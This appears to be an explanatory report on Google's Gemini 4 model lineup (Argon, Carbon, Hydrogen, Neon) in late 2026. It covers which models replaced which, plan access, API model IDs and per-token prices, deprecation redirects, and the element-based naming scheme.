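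Google added Argon to the model menu on 13 October, the date of its *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026). Carbon followed on 10 November for AI Ultra subscribers, and Hydrogen on 12 November. For the next six days, the menu showed names from two generations. The Polish technology site Spider's Web compares it to a periodic table mixed up with an old product range. The site lists 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash-Lite next to Hydrogen, Argon and Carbon, and complains that people who just wanted a quick PDF summary had to guess which model to use.

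Google cleared this up when it added Neon. Paying users now had four choices:

- Auto, for people who would rather let Google choose the model for each prompt
- 4 Hydrogen, for simple questions
- 4 Neon, for deeper analysis
- 4 Carbon, for programming and the most demanding tasks

Constantin and Spider's Web both report that Neon replaced Argon, which had been in the menu for 36 days. Argon was the strongest model in the app until Carbon's wider release, and there was no Gemini 4 model below it until Hydrogen's, so it was the middle model for only the last six days. Google had not given AI Pro subscribers Carbon, so for them Neon replaced the best Gemini 4 model they had.

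The last Pro model disappeared at the same time. Fischer (2026) reports in *Google lança Gemini 4 Neon para substituir Argon; veja o que muda*, on the Brazilian site Canaltech, that Neon replaced both Argon and the old Pro for AI Pro subscribers. Spider's Web confirms that 3.1 Pro disappeared in this update but names only Argon as the model that Neon replaced. In both accounts, these subscribers got one new model in place of two of their stronger ones.

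The timing counts heavily against the idea that Carbon replaced 3.1 Pro, which stayed in the menu for eight days after Carbon arrived on 10 November. Many people who had been using 3.1 Pro could not have switched to Carbon without buying a more expensive plan. Artificial Analysis compared 3.1 Pro with Argon, not Carbon, so its comparisons do not show whether Carbon was the replacement. Carbon resembles Pro only loosely, in that it is now the strongest model in the range, as Pro used to be.

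There is a stronger case that Hydrogen succeeded 3.8 Flash. Google gave Hydrogen the same kind of fast, everyday work, compared it mostly with 3.8 Flash, and made it available to everyone. Spider's Web does not mention 3.8 Flash among the old names still in the menu in the days before Neon, so Google had probably removed it by then, most likely when Hydrogen arrived. But none of the reports on Hydrogen's launch mentions Google removing 3.8 Flash, and すまほん!! says only that Google added Hydrogen to the choices.

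No Gemini 4 model replaced 3.5 Flash-Lite, which is apparently still in use. Paying users can no longer select it by name, but the Auto setting may still use it when Google judges that a prompt needs nothing stronger. Hydrogen is now the lightest model these users can select themselves.

The table omits the replacements Google recommends to developers. "Menu" means the new model replaced the old one in the Gemini app, and "comparison" means Google or Artificial Analysis measured the new model against the old one. Dates show when the new model arrived in the app, unless otherwise noted.

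| Old model | New model | Date in 2026 | Sense of replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Pro (never released) | Argon | 30 September (announcement) | Unconfirmed; the evidence is the timing |
| 3.1 Pro | Argon | 13 October | Comparison only; 3.1 Pro stayed in the menu |
| Argon | Carbon | 10 November | Comparison, and Google's "next frontier model"; Argon stayed in the menu |
| 3.1 Pro | Carbon | 10 November | Unconfirmed in either sense |
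| 3.8 Flash | Hydrogen | 12 November | Comparison; menu place likely but unconfirmed |
| 3.5 Flash | Hydrogen | 12 November | Comparison, for answers in AI Mode |
| Argon | Neon | 18 November | Menu |
| 3.1 Pro | Neon | 18 November | Menu, for AI Pro subscribers |
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | None | 18 November (menu change) | Not replaced; behind Auto for paying users |

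## Which plan gives access to which model

On 9 October 2026, Google removed models from its two cheapest plans, the free plan and AI Plus. Four days later, it began giving Gemini 4 models to subscribers on the two more expensive plans, AI Pro and AI Ultra. Free users got their first Gemini 4 model in November, but in the Gemini app they still cannot choose when to use it.

### The October limits

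In the spring, even free users could use Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google's strongest general model, and the plans differed mainly in how much they let people use it. According to an April version of Google's help page, free users had "basic access", while AI Plus subscribers could send the model up to 30 prompts a day, AI Pro subscribers 100 and AI Ultra subscribers 500.

That changed in the autumn. On 3 October Li (2026), in *Gemini app limiting what models free & AI Plus users can access*, reported that Google had updated a support document with new restrictions. Mehta (2026), in *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans*, gave the details two days later. From 9 October, free users would have only 3.5 Flash-Lite, the cheapest current model. AI Plus subscribers would keep Flash-Lite and Flash, which in the app was apparently 3.6 Flash, but would lose 3.1 Pro. (The summary at the top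 of Mehta's article gives the free model as 3.1 Flash-Lite, probably by mistake.)

Free users lost more than AI Plus subscribers did, because they lost Flash, which Google had spent all summer improving, and had only the tier below it left. AI Plus subscribers lost an eight-month-old preview model, and experienced users already disagreed about whether it was still better than Flash.

AI Pro subscribers gained access to Deep Think, according to the headline of Li's article. Google had used this reasoning mode to sell AI Ultra, and in April only AI Ultra subscribers had it, with a limit of ten prompts a day. The headline contradicts Mehta, who writes that the benefits of both plans stayed the same.

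The new restrictions were in force in Japan on 9 October, as Google had scheduled (石井, 2026, *予告通り。「Gemini」AIモデル/使用量上限変更適用*). That evening in California, *Free Gemini users now on 'Auto' models as app adds thinking levels* (Li, 2026) reported that free users could no longer switch models by hand and that Auto was the only option in their model menu. At first, Flash-Lite was officially the only model available to these users, so Auto was not supposed to have any others to choose from.

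On the same day, Google let all users choose a thinking level, which the app also calls an effort level. Free users could set this level but could not choose the model.

### How a stronger model uses up an allowance

Each plan provides a usage allowance as well as access to models. Google changed how it measures the allowance several months before it restricted access to the models.

Under the April rules, Google set a maximum number of prompts a day for each plan, though long or complex prompts, large files and long conversations could lower that number. On 17 May Google began replacing these maximums with limits based on computing use, at first only for adults. Each prompt now uses more or less of the allowance depending on its complexity, the features it uses and the length of the chat. Google warned that some things would use up the allowance faster, including the Pro model, extended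 thinking, Deep Research and making images or videos.

A stronger model generally needs more computing for each token it produces, and it may also produce more tokens. According to Keverenge, Carbon produces more because it explores a problem at greater length and checks its own work. Google has not given a figure for each model, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an allowance is 100 units, and a typical question uses one unit with Hydrogen and five with Carbon. The subscriber can ask Hydrogen 100 questions or Carbon 20. If a higher thinking level doubles the computing needed, Carbon can answer only ten.

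In Google's Orchestrator coding tests, sharing the work between Carbon and Hydrogen used about a quarter less of the allowance than Carbon alone would have. The saving on a single prompt could be larger or smaller, because Carbon still did part of the work in those tests.

The allowance refreshes every five hours until the subscriber reaches a weekly limit. Someone who uses Carbon heavily on Monday morning can use it again that afternoon, but may reach the weekly limit by Wednesday. Subscribers can buy AI credits to go beyond their limits.

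The new limits are harder to predict than the old ones. In April, subscribers could look up the maximum number of prompts per day, but the new limits do not include one.

### What the plans cost

The US prices below come from Google's subscription page in mid-November. The page lists AI Plus at twice the free allowance, AI Pro at four times the free allowance, and the two versions of AI Ultra at five and twenty times the AI Pro allowance. The table shows each allowance as a multiple of the free one and divides the plan's price by that multiple.

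| Plan | US price per month | Allowance in the Gemini app (free = 1) | Price per unit of allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | 1 | – |
| AI Plus | $4.99 | 2 | $2.50 |
| AI Pro | $19.99 | 4 | $5.00 |
| AI Ultra, smaller version | $99.99 | 20 | $5.00 |
| AI Ultra, larger version | $199.99 | 80 | $2.50 |

AI Plus and the larger AI Ultra plan cost half as much per unit of usage as the two plans priced between them. AI Plus is therefore a reasonable purchase for someone who mostly wants more answers, but its subscribers cannot use their allowance on the stronger models. This comparison excludes the plans' other benefits, such as storage, which is 5 terabytes with AI Pro and 400 gigabytes with AI Plus.

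An AI Pro subscriber who uses a strong model at a high thinking level could run out sooner than a free user who asks Flash-Lite short questions, so four times the allowance does not mean four times as many answers.

Since the plans reached the United States, the price of AI Plus has fallen by about $3 a month and the price of the most expensive plan by $50. AI Pro's price has not changed.

These multiples apply only to the Gemini app. For Antigravity, Google describes the limits only as "entry" for AI Pro, "higher" for the smaller AI Ultra plan and "highest" for the larger one, so subscribers cannot tell how much more coding the extra $100 a month buys.

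### Argon and Carbon, for the higher plans

Argon became available in the Gemini app on 13 October to AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers. AI Plus subscribers, who had just lost access to 3.1 Pro, did not get it. For four weeks AI Pro was the cheapest plan with any Gemini 4 model, and it included the best one Google had released to the public.

AI Pro subscribers lost that position on 10 November, when Kavukcuoglu announced Carbon's wider release. Among consumers, only AI Ultra subscribers got Carbon, in the Gemini app, AI Mode and Antigravity. An AI Pro subscriber who wanted it had to pay at least $80 more a month. Google gave no date for bringing Carbon to cheaper plans.

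Even subscribers to AI Ultra, the most expensive plan, had to meet extra conditions to use Carbon in Search's AI Mode. Keverenge reports that they needed a personal Google account, had to be at least 18 and live in a supported country, and faced a daily limit. *Google Brings Gemini 4 Carbon To AI Mode In Search* (Kanchwala, 2026) likewise describes the model as limited to AI Ultra there.

### Hydrogen, for everyone in some places

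Google released Hydrogen in the Gemini app and Search on 12 November. *Gemini vient de lancer une importante mise à jour gratuite* (Rakt, 2026) describes the model as free in both. But a few days later, Google's subscription page listed only "our Flash-Lite model" for free users, and the cheapest plan it advertised with Hydrogen was AI Plus.

Free users of the app cannot select Hydrogen, but under the Auto setting Google can send a prompt to it when it judges that the prompt calls for it. Other prompts presumably go to Flash-Lite. AI Plus subscribers can pick Hydrogen themselves, so in the app they are paying partly to be sure of getting it. Google has not explained how it chooses or how often free users' prompts reach the better model, and either could easily change when its computers are busy.

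Hydrogen is the default model in Search's AI Mode, including for free accounts, according to *Google Brings Gemini 4 Neon to Search AI Mode* (Faisal, 2026). Free users who want an answer from Hydrogen are therefore better off asking in Search than in the Gemini app.

Access is stricter in Antigravity, where Hydrogen was available only to AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers, according to HelenTech's *Google、新 AI モデル「Gemini 4 Hydrogen」を発表* (2026). The writer found the model in both the app and Antigravity with a personal AI Pro account, which confirms the paid access but doesn't show what free users had. Google offers people without a plan unlimited code completions and command requests in Antigravity, with a basic weekly limit, but does not name the model they get. It lists no Antigravity benefit for AI Plus, so those subscribers probably have the same access as free users.

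### Neon, first in the app and then in Search

Google released Neon to AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November, as Levytam (2026) reported in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon for Faster Coding and Analysis*. Unlike Argon and Carbon, Neon did not go to security teams first. This was a considerable improvement for AI Pro subscribers, who got a model that scored about as well as Carbon on the Artificial Analysis index without needing the more expensive plan.

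At first, AI Pro subscribers had Neon only in the Gemini app, not in Search. In mid-November, Google's subscription page listed Carbon among AI Ultra's Search benefits but named no Gemini model among AI Pro's. Since everyone had Hydrogen in AI Mode, AI Pro subscribers seem to have had no better Gemini 4 model there than free users.

Google closed this gap on 3 December, 15 days after Neon's launch. *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Robby Stein, a vice president of Google Search, promising all AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers "fast help on your tougher, multi-step Qs". According to IT之家's *谷歌搜索引擎接入Gemini 4 Neon，AI Mode可手动切换模型* (2026), they have to select Neon in AI Mode's model menu, so subscribers who don't will still get Hydrogen.

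The release covers subscribers worldwide, but Faisal notes that it is happening in stages, so some may not see Neon for a few days. Google has not announced Neon's limits in AI Mode or whether free users will get it there.

### AI Plus, Carbon and Argon in early December

AI Plus now includes Hydrogen. Google's subscription page listed "our Flash model" for the plan in late October and "Gemini 4 Hydrogen" by mid-November. Google made the same substitution for AI Pro and AI Ultra, which is further evidence that Hydrogen replaced Flash in the app. Hydrogen also made up for much of what AI Plus subscribers lost in October, since it is probably much stronger than 3.1 Pro, which Google had removed from their plan.

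AI Pro does not appear to have gained Carbon. In mid-November Google listed Carbon only under AI Ultra, and Google executives did not mention any change to it when they announced Neon for AI Pro subscribers in December. Faisal's article is less clear, because it lists Hydrogen, Neon and Carbon together as choices for "paying users" in AI Mode without separating the two plans. But Faisal does not report that Google had extended Carbon to AI Pro, and such a change would probably have attracted some attention.

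It is harder to trace which plans included Argon. In mid-November, Google's subscription page still advertised AI Pro with the words "Includes Gemini 4 Argon" above the plan, and a banner at the top listed AI Pro and AI Ultra as the options for people looking for the model. On 18 November, Google replaced Argon with Neon in the app's menu. Anyone who subscribed that week to use Argon had it only briefly, though Neon scores about ten points higher on the index.

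Consumers no longer seem able to select Argon in the Gemini app, and Faisal does not list it among the three models in AI Mode. Antigravity is the only place where it may still be available. On 13 November, before Neon arrived, HelenTech was still recommending Argon or Carbon for designing systems and tracking down obscure bugs.

The subscription page was already a poor guide to the models. It advertised Carbon at the top but further down called 3.1 Pro "our leading model", even though Argon and Carbon were both much stronger.

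The table below shows access as of 5 December 2026, the date of Faisal's article. The AI Mode entries are the most recent. The Gemini app entries combine Google's mid-November list with the menu change of 18 November, and the Antigravity entries date from the launches of Carbon and Hydrogen. Neon is marked "Unconfirmed" for Antigravity because the reports of its launch do not list the plans that include it, though Artificial Analysis has tested the model with that software.

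| Place | Model | Free | AI Plus | AI Pro | AI Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini app | 3.5 Flash-Lite | Through Auto | Possibly through Auto | Possibly through Auto | Possibly through Auto |
| Gemini app | Hydrogen | Through Auto, when Google chooses it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini app | Neon | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini app | Carbon | No | No | No | Yes |
| Gemini app | Argon | No | No | No, since 18 November | No, since 18 November |
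| AI Mode | Hydrogen | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI Mode | Neon | No | No | Yes, arriving in stages | Yes, arriving in stages |
| AI Mode | Carbon | No | No | No | Yes, in supported countries |
| AI Mode | Argon | No | No | Not in the menu | Not in the menu |
| Antigravity | Hydrogen | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Antigravity | Neon | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Antigravity | Carbon | No | No | No | Yes |
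| Antigravity | Argon | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

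## Model IDs, prices and migration in the Gemini API

Google's consumer plans do not include API use, according to Puter's *Gemini API Pricing* (2026). However, the AI Pro and AI Ultra plans include larger quotas in Google AI Studio, the website where developers try out models, according to *Gemini Docs* (2026), Tech Dev Notes' log of changes to Google's documentation.

When Google removed Argon from the app's menu, subscribers saw a new list and picked another model. But a program keeps sending the same model ID until a developer edits it, so its owner needs to know how Google handles requests for retired models.

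### The IDs and their release status

The IDs of the four new models consist of the family, generation and element. All four went straight to general availability, though security teams had early access to Argon and Carbon. Businesses had complained in September that the newest Pro model was still a preview, and they now had several strong models that were generally available.

The Gemini 4 dates in this table come from Google's developer changelog. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026) reproduces the later part of that changelog.

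| Model | Model ID | Release status | Free API use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argon | gemini-4-argon | Generally available since 13 October; deprecated on 1 December | No |
| Carbon | gemini-4-carbon | Generally available since 10 November | No |
| Hydrogen | gemini-4-hydrogen | Generally available since 12 November | Yes |
| Neon | gemini-4-neon | Generally available since 18 November | No |
| 3.1 Pro | gemini-3.1-pro-preview | Preview since 19 February | No |

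Organisations in the Fairwind Program use separate IDs for the versions with fewer guardrails, such as gemini-4-neon-cyber-permissive. Not every Gemini 4 ID includes an element name; for example, Google released a voice model on 2 December with the ID gemini-4-live.

Some programs send an alias, such as gemini-flash-latest, instead of an exact model ID. Google decides which model each alias points to, and in May it pointed this one to 3.5 Flash. The changelog entries for the four Gemini 4 releases do not mention any aliases, so gemini-flash-latest does not necessarily point to Hydrogen.

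### Free use of Hydrogen

Google calls free use of the API a "free tier", a term unrelated to the Pro and Flash tiers. In mid-November, Hydrogen was the only Gemini 4 model with a free tier, according to Digital Matters' *Gemini 4 Hydrogen Is Generally Available* (2026). Google released Neon the following day for paying developers only.

Free users of the Gemini app cannot select Hydrogen, but developers can call it by name through the API without paying.

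Under Google's May price list, free users could call only some models and had lower rate limits than paying customers. Google also used free users' content, but not paying customers', to improve its products. The free tier is therefore fine for trying out Hydrogen, but a company would be unwise to send confidential documents through it.

### What Google charges per token

Hydrogen costs $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens. Neon costs twice as much. Carbon's introductory price of $2 and $10 ended on 30 November, and it now costs $4 and $20. Google's *What's new in Gemini 4 Argon* confirms that Argon had the same offer with the same end date.

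If a company sends Hydrogen 1 million input tokens and gets 200,000 output tokens back, it pays $1.50 for the input and $1.50 for the output (at $7.50 per million tokens), or $3 in total. The table gives the same calculation for the other models.

| Model | Input price per million tokens | Output price per million tokens | Cost of the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 Flash, until 31 December | $0.75 | $3.75 | $1.50 |
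| Hydrogen | $1.50 | $7.50 | $3.00 |
| Neon | $3.00 | $15.00 | $6.00 |
| Carbon or Argon, until 30 November | $2.00 | $10.00 | $4.00 |
| Carbon or Argon, from 1 December | $4.00 | $20.00 | $8.00 |
| 3.1 Pro, prompts up to 200,000 tokens | $2.00 | $12.00 | $4.40 |
| 3.1 Pro, longer prompts | $4.00 | $18.00 | $7.60 |

From Neon's release on 18 November until the end of the month, Carbon was cheaper per token than Neon, although Google was presenting Neon as the way to save money. The example cost $4 with Carbon and $6 with Neon. From 1 December, Carbon cost a third more than Neon.

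The 3.1 Pro prices are from May, and that model's cost depends on how the company divides up its work. Ten prompts of 100,000 tokens each would cost $4.40 in total, including the output, while four prompts of 250,000 tokens would cost $7.60. A business with very long documents would therefore pay less for Neon than for the old Pro model, and only slightly more for Carbon. With short prompts, 3.1 Pro is still cheaper than both. (Nobody could send the whole example as one request to a Gemini 4 model, because input and output share a limit of about 1.05 million tokens.)

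According to APIYI, a company that resells access to AI models, 3.8 Flash costs half the $1.50 and $7.50 that Google originally charged for 3.6 Flash. This price is temporary, and Digital Matters notes that 3.8 Flash is cheaper than Hydrogen only until 31 December. If Google then returns to the original 3.6 Flash price, the two models will cost the same, and there will be little reason to choose 3.8 Flash for new work.

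Two discounts can reduce the bill below these figures. Google charges half price for batches of requests that can wait. It also charges less for cached input, which is text it has stored because a program repeatedly sends it at the start of a prompt, such as a long set of instructions. Cached input for Carbon costs $0.20 per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal rate.

From 12 January 2027, Google will charge 1.25 times the normal input price to store text in the cache with Hydrogen and Neon, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026), which cover Google's separate service for businesses. Storing a long prompt and never reusing it would then cost more than sending it without a cache.

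### Why the cheapest token may not give the cheapest answer

Developers cannot work out what a request will cost from the token price alone, because the cost also depends on how many tokens the model uses. These include the tokens it uses for reasoning, which Google bills as output even though most users never read them.

Artificial Analysis measured Hydrogen's average cost per task at $1.87 at the high thinking level and $3.16 at xhigh. The price per token was the same at both levels, but the average task cost 69% more at xhigh, where the model scored three points higher on the firm's index.

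The difference in cost per task between models can also be larger than the difference in their token prices. Carbon's tokens cost about 2.7 times as much as Hydrogen's at standard rates, but at the high level its average task cost $7.76, about 4.1 times as much as Hydrogen's. Carbon probably used about 50% more tokens, though caching makes this a rough estimate.

By the same figures, Carbon's average task would have cost about $3.88 during the twelve days it was half price, well below Neon's $6.44 at xhigh. But Neon at high matched Carbon's score for less than half of Carbon's standard cost, so it would still have been slightly cheaper than Carbon at the introductory price. A developer who switched to Carbon that month because its tokens were cheaper may have saved nothing.

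These are averages over one firm's tests. A company that mostly extracts dates from invoices will use far fewer reasoning tokens than one that repairs software, so it could estimate its costs better by running a few hundred of its own tasks than by relying on these averages.

### Retired models and their substitutes

When Google deprecates a model, it tells developers to stop using it and explains what will happen to their requests. In June it shut down the 2.0 Flash models and named substitutes, but this autumn it more often redirected requests to another model and billed them at that model's price.

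| Old model ID | Date of notice | Redirected from | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemini-3.5-flash | 8 October | 8 October | gemini-3.6-flash |
| gemini-3.7-flash | 8 October | 8 October | gemini-3.8-flash |
| gemini-2.5-pro | 2 November | 1 December | gemini-3.8-flash |
| gemini-2.5-flash | 2 November | 1 December | gemini-3.5-flash-lite |
| gemini-4-argon | 1 December | 15 December | gemini-4-carbon |

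Google does not appear to have announced a shutdown date for 3.1 Pro. Its changelog has no shutdown notice for the model in the entries up to 13 October or in those from 27 October to 3 December, and Google Cloud still listed the model as supported on 16 November.

The same changelog entries contain no notice for 3.8 Flash. In November, Google made the model available from data centres in Canada and Japan and let businesses train their own versions of it. Google has published advice on moving from 3.8 Flash to Hydrogen, so Hydrogen is the recommended upgrade, but developers can keep using 3.8 Flash for now.

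The notice for 2.5 Pro matters more to the businesses that complained in September. Google's September promise to keep the 2.5 models running until further notice lasted about six weeks. The developer who had expected 2.5 Pro to disappear in October was right to worry, although the date was wrong. That date may have come from Google's documentation, which, according to Tech Dev Notes, listed shutdown dates for the 2.5 models until early August.

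Google chose 3.8 Flash as the substitute for 2.5 Pro, rather than another Pro model or a Gemini 4 model. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* describes it as "often approaching the performance of higher-cost frontier models". The change should at least save money. At the May price for shorter prompts, the worked example would have cost $3.25 with 2.5 Pro and $1.50 with 3.8 Flash. Companies that doubt Flash can handle their work have to choose a stronger model and change the ID themselves.

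### Argon's short life in the API

Google deprecated Argon on 1 December, seven weeks after making it generally available. On 11 November, Keverenge reported that Google still recommended Argon over Carbon for most coding and office work.

From 15 December, API requests for Argon will go to Carbon. By then, developers will have paid Argon's full price for only two weeks. In the Gemini app, however, Neon replaced Argon. Google suggests Neon to developers who want faster answers and a smaller bill, but they have to switch to it themselves.

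Argon's history weakens the usual advice to choose stable models over previews. In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview support lifecycle*, a thread on Google's forum, Vu_Thanh_Tung asked what would happen to a program that relied on a preview and was told that businesses should consider stable models. But Google gave two weeks' notice for Argon, a stable model, which is the minimum it promises for previews. It redirected requests for 3.7 Flash, also stable, after eight weeks with no earlier warning in the changelog. 3.1 Pro has been running as a preview for more than nine months.

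After a redirect, unlike a shutdown, a program keeps working, but its answers may change. In the forum thread *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, one user who wrote scenarios complained that 3.1 Pro was much worse at writing, especially humour. That is one person's taste, but a coding benchmark would not have revealed the problem. Google Cloud recommends testing thoroughly before moving to any newer model, but a company that learns of a redirect two weeks ahead has little time to do so.

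Businesses that use Google Cloud instead of the Gemini API may have more time to migrate. On 16 November, Google Cloud still listed 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash as supported, more than five weeks after the Gemini API began redirecting requests for them.

### Settings that developers must change

Moving from Argon to Carbon requires no new code, because both models have the same request format and rate limits. Google still asks developers to check their thinking level, maximum output tokens and request timeout before 15 December, since Carbon can reason for longer.

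The output maximum is the easiest of these to get wrong. According to Tech Dev Notes, Google says that the maximum covers both the reasoning and the visible answer, and that it still charges for the reasoning when a model reaches the maximum. A maximum that was more than enough for Argon could cut Carbon off partway through an answer or before it starts one, and the company using it would still pay for the reasoning.

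Developers who choose Neon instead should set the thinking level themselves. The default is medium for Argon and high for Neon, so changing only the model ID also increases the amount of reasoning.

Programs written for the 2.5 models need more work. Many of them set a thinking budget, a cap on reasoning tokens, which Google has replaced with thinking levels. On Google Cloud, Hydrogen and Neon return an error if a program sends a thinking budget or asks for the old "minimal" level. This could affect people who have already migrated once. APIYI tells its customers to set the budget to zero on 3.8 Flash because that model no longer accepts "minimal", but the same fix would fail on Hydrogen.

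Google has also dropped the settings for sampling, the partly random process by which a model picks its next token. A low "temperature" used to make answers more predictable. According to Google Cloud, newer Flash and Flash-Lite models have ignored temperature since July, and the settings that discourage repetition now cause an error. Ignoring a setting may cause more trouble than returning an error, because a company could go on believing that it had made its answers more consistent.

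Developers can no longer write the first few words of the newer models' answers, which some did to force a particular format. Google also checks "thought signatures" more strictly. A program must return these pieces of data unchanged when it sends the model the result of a tool, such as a database search, so that the model can continue its earlier reasoning.

Gemini 4's limit of a million output tokens does not apply to an ordinary request. On Google Cloud, Hydrogen and Neon stop after 65,536 tokens, about the same limit as the older models. To get a longer answer, a program has to ask the model to continue from where it stopped or run the job in the background.

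## What an element name tells a user, and whether the old tiers survive

Google does not appear to have explained publicly why it named its models after chemical elements. In announcing Argon and Neon, Kavukcuoglu described the work each model was meant for. Google has, however, told the history of the name Gemini in some detail. Journalists have offered their own interpretations of the element names.

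Unlike Pro and Flash, names such as Carbon and Neon don't lead users to expect one model to be better than the other. That could explain the change, since Google reportedly held back Gemini 3.5 Pro because it was not clearly better than Flash. But no one at Google seems to have given this as the reason, and the new names may be internal code names that Google never replaced.

### Code names that may have stuck

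Google has usually dropped its code names before a launch. Pearl (2026), in *Right on Cue, Google Is Reportedly on the Verge of Shipping*, cited a Wall Street Journal report that Gemini 3.8 Flash was also known as "Skimaki". Google released the model the next day without "Skimaki" in its name. Some months earlier, Google had tested two models on the Arena comparison site as Fierce Falcon and Ghost Falcon, according to TestingCatalog's *Google tests Gemini 3 Flash model on LM Arena*. TestingCatalog thought they might be versions of Gemini 3 Flash or Gemini 3 Pro, and neither code name became a product name.

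On 7 November, five days before Gemini 4 Hydrogen launched, 何 (2026) reported in *Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen模型傳聞不斷 官方僅證實Argon與Carbon* that people on the social network X were already discussing the model, although Google had confirmed only Argon and Carbon. The rumour described Hydrogen as a Flash model. The technology site Shattered expected it to cost less than Argon, if it existed, and expected official news of the model within weeks, perhaps under a different name. Google kept the Hydrogen name and set the price at less than half of Argon's standard rate.

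This fits the idea that Hydrogen began as a code name, but it could also have been the planned public name, leaked a little early. The rumour could even have been a guess, since Google had already announced two models named after elements. Evidence that Google staff were using an element name before Google announced Argon on 30 September would be much more convincing, but the Hydrogen rumour appeared more than five weeks after that date.

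### Looking for an order in the periodic table

A customer who remembers some chemistry might expect the element names to show how the models rank. Chemists order elements by atomic number, the number of protons in the nucleus. *Understanding the Periodic Table* (2025) covers the elements in that order, with hydrogen first, carbon sixth, neon tenth and argon eighteenth. Sorting these four by weight gives the same order.

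The table compares that order with the models' standard prices and their scores on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, all at the high thinking level.

| Model | Atomic number | Approximate atomic weight | Input price per million tokens | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 1 | 1 | $1.50 | 51 |
| Carbon | 6 | 12 | $4.00 | 59 at launch, 60 by mid-November |
| Neon | 10 | 20 | $3.00 | about 60 |
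| Argon | 18 | 40 | $4.00 | 50 |

An element's atomic weight doesn't tell a user how strong the model is. Argon, the heaviest of the four, has the lowest score, and Google sells Hydrogen, the lightest, for simple questions.

Price follows atomic weight more closely. Hydrogen is the lightest and the cheapest, and Neon is lighter and cheaper than Argon. Carbon is the exception, because it is lighter than Neon but costs more, the same as Argon. AI Ultra subscribers now choose between Carbon and Neon in the Gemini app, and anyone who relied on atomic weight would rank those two in the wrong order.

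Spider's Web reads the names as a scale, with light hydrogen for quick everyday questions, heavy carbon for the most complex projects and the noble gas neon in between. This matches the jobs Google gives the models but not the chemistry, since a neon atom weighs about two-thirds more than a carbon atom. The scale makes more sense if people think of the materials instead of the atoms, because a lump of coal feels heavier than the gas in a neon sign. Even then, it doesn't explain why Google named its first frontier model of this generation after another gas.

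Google announced Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon in alphabetical order, which has nothing to do with the models' strength. The order may be a coincidence, since four names in random order would be alphabetical one time in 24.

### Memorising the menu

Google has made a feature of the theme. In mid-November it added a model picker in the form of a periodic table to AI Studio. 知识引力场 (2026), in *谷歌AI Studio实装元素周期表模型选择器*, a short post on a Chinese finance site, reacted with disbelief. The writer could not tell which element was supposed to be big and which small, and suspected that many people in English-speaking countries would not know how to pronounce all the names or which elements they referred to. (This seems less likely for carbon than for argon.)

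The same post described OpenAI's "planet" names and the literary names of Anthropic's Claude models as more intuitive. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) mentions GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, an example of each from the days around Argon's announcement.

Anthropic's names partly show how its models rank. A haiku is shorter than a sonnet, and an opus is usually a major work, so people could guess the order of Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus without having used them. But Anthropic has since added Claude Fable at the top of its range, and a fable is usually short. OpenAI's names are not much clearer than Google's. Sol and Astra are Latin for the Sun and stars, not planets, and it is hard to tell which should be the stronger model.

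Anthropic's names also have the advantage of lasting across versions. Someone who learned what Sonnet meant a few versions ago can make a reasonable guess about Sonnet 5.5. Google has not yet released a second version of any element model, so users can't know whether what they learn about Hydrogen will apply to the next generation. Learning what Argon meant was mostly wasted effort, because Google removed it from the app within weeks.

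The case for names without a built-in rank is that the models' order changes from one ranking to another. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 models took the top three places on Arena's text ranking of 22 November, with Carbon at 1,528 points, Argon at 1,520 and Neon at 1,512. On Arena's agent ranking, Claude Fable 5.2 came first, Neon second, Carbon fourth and Argon eleventh. Constantin reports that Neon was third on the Artificial Analysis index, just ahead of Carbon.

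| Ranking, November 2026 | Order of the three models |
|---|---|
| Arena, text | Carbon, Argon, Neon |
| Arena, agents | Neon, Carbon, Argon |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, best setting | Neon, Carbon, Argon |

The differences on the text ranking are small. Arena's scores work roughly like chess ratings, so Carbon's 16-point lead over Neon means people would prefer its answer about 52% of the time. Argon ranks second on text but eleventh on agents. That difference is much more useful to know, and users could not have learned it from a name like Pro. 杨 sees a clear division of work among the three: Carbon for security and long-range planning, Argon as the all-rounder, and Neon for practical business tasks.

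That is a reasonable defence of the names, but it relies on customers learning what each model is good at, and Google announced Argon's retirement from the API six days after 杨's article. It is also unclear how much Google believes the models are unranked, since it still tells app users to use Hydrogen for simple questions and Carbon for the hardest work.

The complaint about memorising the names is fairly weak in the app, where paying users see only three element names, each with a description, and can leave the choice to Auto. It is stronger for developers reading a bill or someone else's program, who may see only gemini-4-neon and have to look up whether that is a big or small model. With the old names they could at least make a first guess, although by September the guess that Pro was better than Flash was often wrong.

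### The old tiers in the leaked code

Google may have kept the old tiers. On 6 December 自由時報 described leaked code that sorts Gemini 4 models into categories, including Flash-Lite, Flash and Pro. Argon, Carbon and Neon are all under Pro. The newspaper does not say which product the code came from, and Google has not confirmed the unreleased names in it.

If the code is genuine, Google still assigns its new models to the old tiers, but the code does not show why. The tiers might determine how much of a user's allowance a prompt uses, or they might be left over from an older menu.

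The classification matches how Google sells the models. Google kept Argon, Carbon and Neon for its more expensive plans and for paying developers, while Hydrogen is free in some form. The newspaper does not report Hydrogen's category, but Flash is the obvious one, given the rumours before its launch and Google's comparisons with 3.8 Flash.

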